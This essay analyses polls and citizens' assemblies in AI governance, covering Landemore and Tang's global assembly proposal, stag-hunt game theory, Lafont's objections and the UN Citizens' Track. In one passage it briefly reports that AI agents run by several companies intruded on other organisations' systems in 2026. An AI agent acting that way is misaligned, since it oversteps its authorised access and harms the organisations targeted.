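Polls inform governments, but politicians can cite the results they like and ignore the rest. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump still rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was entitled to, because elected officials may disagree with their voters. Any political damage would come at the next election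 and will probably be small, since very few voters in Jain's poll treated AI as a top issue.

Campaigners sometimes read too much into polls. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important choices without being accountable to anyone. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Those figures are good evidence that many people want something different from what they are getting, but they don't show which new institution the same people would trust to run it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly says that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge particular proposals.

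Interviews carry no mandate, but they need very little authority to be useful. If one nurse tells an interviewer that nobody on her ward can override a faulty dosing system, the hospital regulator should investigate at once, whatever share of nurses have the same problem. Her interview is reason enough for an inspection, and the inspectors' findings may then justify a rule.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

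The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, published their proposal eleven days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. It revives an idea for global public deliberation that Landemore (2023) put forward with Tang and Andrew Sorota. In the new essay, Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies can't just agree to slow down, even if all their leaders want to, because each company fears its rivals will carry on. The United States and China have the same problem with each other. The two races are linked, since American companies and officials oppose binding rules on the grounds that China would win.

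Landemore and Tang compare both races to a *stag hunt*, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a much smaller meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a company or country can gain by racing on.

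Some invented numbers show how much depends on trust. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 3 |

If the country believes that its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. With more players, trust in each one has to be higher. If a company has four rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is only 66% (0.9⁴). The company would race, even though it preferred a shared slowdown and expected each rival to slow down.

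Landemore and Tang argue that each player needs assurance that the others are keeping to the agreement, and that no world government has to force them to comply. That assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, which would help with verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk levels they check for, so a rival company has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want the assurance to come from a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

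The argument works only if governments value a shared slowdown above a lead. Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A trustworthy report that China had slowed down would not persuade Washington to do the same, because that is when Washington would gain most by racing. Trump's remark about winning sounds much more like this second game. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the country in the lead. That is true if the danger is as great as they think, but leaders have to believe it before assurance can help. An assembly might do more good by making racing unpopular, which would lower its value for politicians who face competitive elections, though China's leaders do not.

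Even in a true stag hunt, ordinary citizens may not be the best witnesses. Members of an assembly can't tell from a visit to a data centre whether a company is secretly training a model. They would have to rely on inspectors, and governments could rely on those inspectors directly, as they do on the International Atomic Energy Agency's at nuclear sites. Assembly members do have the advantage that a company can't hire or court them years in advance, because they are chosen by lot. They could decide what counts as too fast and leave inspectors to check who is exceeding the limit.

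The American and Chinese governments would also have to trust the people who ran the lottery, funded the assembly and picked the experts. If the organisers allocated seats by population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The American government would probably object to that, and the Chinese government to anything much more favourable to Americans. Each might also suspect that the other's citizens were afraid to speak freely.

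DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, finds the idea of a global assembly appealing but points out that no public authority could enforce its results, and it prefers local and regional assemblies. Landemore and Tang can answer that a stag hunt doesn't need enforcement, but that answer fails if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why citizens who weren't there should defer

The main objection in principle comes from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that a political system becomes less democratic when mini-publics make its decisions. Supporters like mini-publics because random selection makes them a *mirror* of the population, while information and discussion act as a *filter* that improves opinions. Lafont argues that using either quality to justify giving mini-publics power undermines the other.

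If a panel should decide because deliberation gives it better judgement, there is no particular reason for it to mirror the public. Experts might judge better still. Organisers could add well-informed foreigners, or exclude anyone with a stake in the matter, as courts do when they choose a jury. The same argument also makes it hard to explain why uninformed people should vote in elections.

Deliberation changes panel members' views, which is a problem for the argument that a panel should decide because its members are like everyone else. In the invented licensing example, support among participants matched the public's at 40% before deliberation and rose to 55% afterward, and a decision would rest on the later figure. A citizen who opposed licensing, as most of the country did, would have to obey a law because some strangers had changed their minds after discussions she never heard. Lafont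 calls this *blind deference*.

Some of Lafont's critics answer that everybody relies on other people's judgement in politics, and that this isn't blind if you decide for yourself whom to trust and how far. An opponent of licensing could read the assembly's briefing, see how the members voted and conclude that they had probably got it right. This is a good defence of assemblies that advise but a poor one of assemblies that decide, since the opponent has to obey the law whether or not she finds them convincing. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont's reply to critics, defends using mini-publics to help the wider public take part in politics.

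The objection gets stronger as the population grows. In GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, a response to a proposal for a permanent European assembly argues that having a few randomly chosen people speak for Europeans would not make them feel any more ownership of the EU's institutions. Both sides of that debate agree that the wider public has largely ignored the EU's existing citizens' panels. A global assembly would have to represent about eighteen times as many people as a European one.

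Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, doesn't mention Lafont, but parts of it would serve as a reply. Landemore's goal is a global constitution for AI that no court could enforce. It would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which states can damage their reputations by ignoring. Nobody would have to obey the constitution merely because an assembly had approved it. Landemore also wants to combine assemblies with referendums where possible, so that people who hadn't taken part could vote on the results.

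A referendum can give a citizens' assembly's recommendations authority, as it did in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly there recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 64% of its members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Only the voters could change the constitution, and they did so in 2018 by 66% to 34%. Nobody had to defer to the assembly, because everyone had a vote. Voters who haven't followed an assembly's discussions may disregard what its members learned, but in a democracy they are entitled to. There is no global electorate to vote on a constitution for the whole world, so a global assembly would need many national referendums, which might produce different results.

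### Speed, and who supplies the tools

Assemblies are slow, and Landemore accepts there may not be time to organise one in every country. Her plan therefore has three stages. AI models would first consult a large share of humanity through AI companies' chatbots and produce an interim draft within months. People would then discuss the draft together online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

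She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since it would come from a possibly unrepresentative part of humanity. She defends it by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. But the United States ratified its constitution in 1788 and did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. If transformative AI brings irreversible changes, people left out of the interim draft may not get a chance to correct it.

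The first stage also depends on the companies whose behaviour is in question. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading AI models and people in 88 countries, which found that the models often showed more extreme values than the average person. She proposes having several models check one another and breaking the results down by region, but a few companies would still control all the models. This is hard to reconcile with her September essay, where she gives the assembly's independence from those companies as the reason for rivals to trust it.

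Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, finds the same weakness in public consultations more generally. Governments often lack the staff to inspect the AI tools they buy, so private suppliers decide which comments people see first and how to summarise them. If 200 of 10,000 people raise a problem affecting one immigrant neighbourhood, a program may file their comments under "community impact". Officials would then read a report that seems complete without learning of the problem. Weinberg recommends showing people how the program classified their comments and letting them object.

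### What an assembly should and should not decide

A more modest proposal is to give assemblies only the tasks that suit them, of which Xiyue (2026) distinguishes four in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*.

| Task | Suitable for an assembly? | Xiyue's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes | It calls for judgement about shared aims, and members can take their time |
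| Finding out what went wrong in a technical incident | No | Specialists have to work quickly, and some details may be dangerous to share |
| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits in advance | Officials must act fast, but within limits the public has accepted |
| Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Members can compare what officials did with agreed norms |

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. A citizens' assembly could have decided beforehand whether a regulator may shut down a model for a week on suspicion alone, and judged afterwards whether the regulator had abused that power. It would not have helped work out how the agents carried out the intrusions.

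Values and technical facts are harder to separate when the question is how fast AI should develop. Assembly members might accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for cures for major diseases, but not a one-in-ten chance, and experts disagree about which is closer to the truth. The assembly could say that companies must stop if the risk rises above a certain level. Whoever estimates the risk would then largely decide whether companies have to stop, so members should also have a say in who makes the estimate and what happens when estimates conflict.

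Technical difficulty doesn't rule out useful advice from the public. During the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, a panel of members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance followed the event and questioned experts over four days. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says that their recommendations added depth to the summit's discussions. Davies led the panel's development, so his verdict isn't independent, but his account suggests that four days are enough to produce recommendations.

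### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

Davies is also one of the main advocates of a *Citizens' Track*, a permanent channel for public deliberation within the UN's new yearly talks on AI. *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (Davies and Colom, 2025) argued for the track nine months before the first meeting. It called for the UN's scientific panel on AI to study public attitudes and warned that companies could co-opt public consultations by paying for them.

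In a white paper published on the day the talks opened (University of Sheffield, 2026), Davies and his co-authors ask the UN to create "docking points", places in its process where officials have to consider what assemblies have found. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the staff who would link them to global talks. The submission to the UN is more specific, suggesting that assemblies could help write the agenda, question experts by video and have their own slots in the main sessions. Organisers would then track which of the assemblies' ideas had influenced the talks and report back to the assemblies.

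That last step matters most because it would expose a consultation that was only for show. The Citizens' Track would still have no power to decide anything, so Lafont's objection applies to it much less than to a binding assembly. The submission also says that affected communities should make decisions at the lowest possible level, so a village could discuss a nearby data centre without waiting for discussions in Geneva.

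The first UN dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A short version of the co-chairs' conclusions, published by the UN Innovation Network, lists four areas of growing agreement and calls for companies, governments and other groups to work together, but doesn't mention citizens' assemblies. The campaign has another chance in New York in May 2027. It hopes to see hundreds of community assemblies and has the support of about thirty organisations, but Connected by Data (2026), its interim secretariat, reports that it has no dedicated budget.

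### Edinburgh's call for a standing assembly

The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day event in March, where 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, charities and the wider public worked in groups at 13 tables, with each group writing three proposals. Groups at several tables independently asked for a standing assembly that would include children. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* addresses the request to the UK Government and cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful say in government decisions about AI.

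A permanent assembly could follow up its own recommendations, which a panel that disbands after four days can't do. But the proposal for one came from a *stakeholder assembly*, made up largely of representatives of organisations rather than people drawn by lot. People who work on public policy may be keener on new public bodies than most citizens are.

The university also had a lot to gain. Its report recommends that the university be the assembly's institutional partner and that the government guarantee long-term funding for the supercomputer it hosts. The university designed the event, and its staff gave most of the opening talks. The report acknowledges that the recommendations are the university's, "shaped by" the discussions, and not a word-for-word record of what participants proposed. Edinburgh has expertise in deliberation and might be a good choice, but a government that set up the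 assembly could still invite other institutions to compete for the role and have someone else choose the speakers whenever members discussed university funding.

### What governments have done with the results

Officials can easily praise an assembly and then do nothing. Weinberg describes a recurrent complaint that citizens deliberate and make recommendations, but the official response is unclear or never comes.

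President Emmanuel Macron made an unusually strong promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate when he said he would pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. In June 2020 its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways. The government weakened others. Members had wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. Early that year, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals. They did influence the law, but Macron's promise led them to expect much more and gave them a standard by which to judge the government in public.

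The recent mini-publics on AI had no comparable promise behind them. A university led the Swiss assembly, so politicians can ignore its proposals without breaking their word. Snohomish County's council has recognised its assembly's work, but that doesn't oblige the council to create the oversight board that assembly members asked for. Colorado's legislators set out to rewrite the state's AI law after the Stanford poll, but the poll may not have influenced them, since companies and consumer groups had also been arguing over the law. To find out, someone would have to compare the participants' views with each change in the bill and ask legislators whether they had read the results.

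The clearest case of influence on AI policy comes from a smaller project, a discussion about generative AI in schools that England's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers used a ready-made kit to hold conversations in their classrooms, and more than 1,000 students took part in six weeks. Many of them stressed that AI should not damage the relationship between students and teachers. According to Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, the department changed its standards for AI in schools as a result.

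The students weren't a random sample, and they had no power to decide. But the department had asked for their views on rules it was responsible for and could change. The Swiss members were making requests of governments that hadn't sought their views. A global assembly on the pace of AI would be in a similar position unless the US and Chinese governments had agreed beforehand to respond to it.
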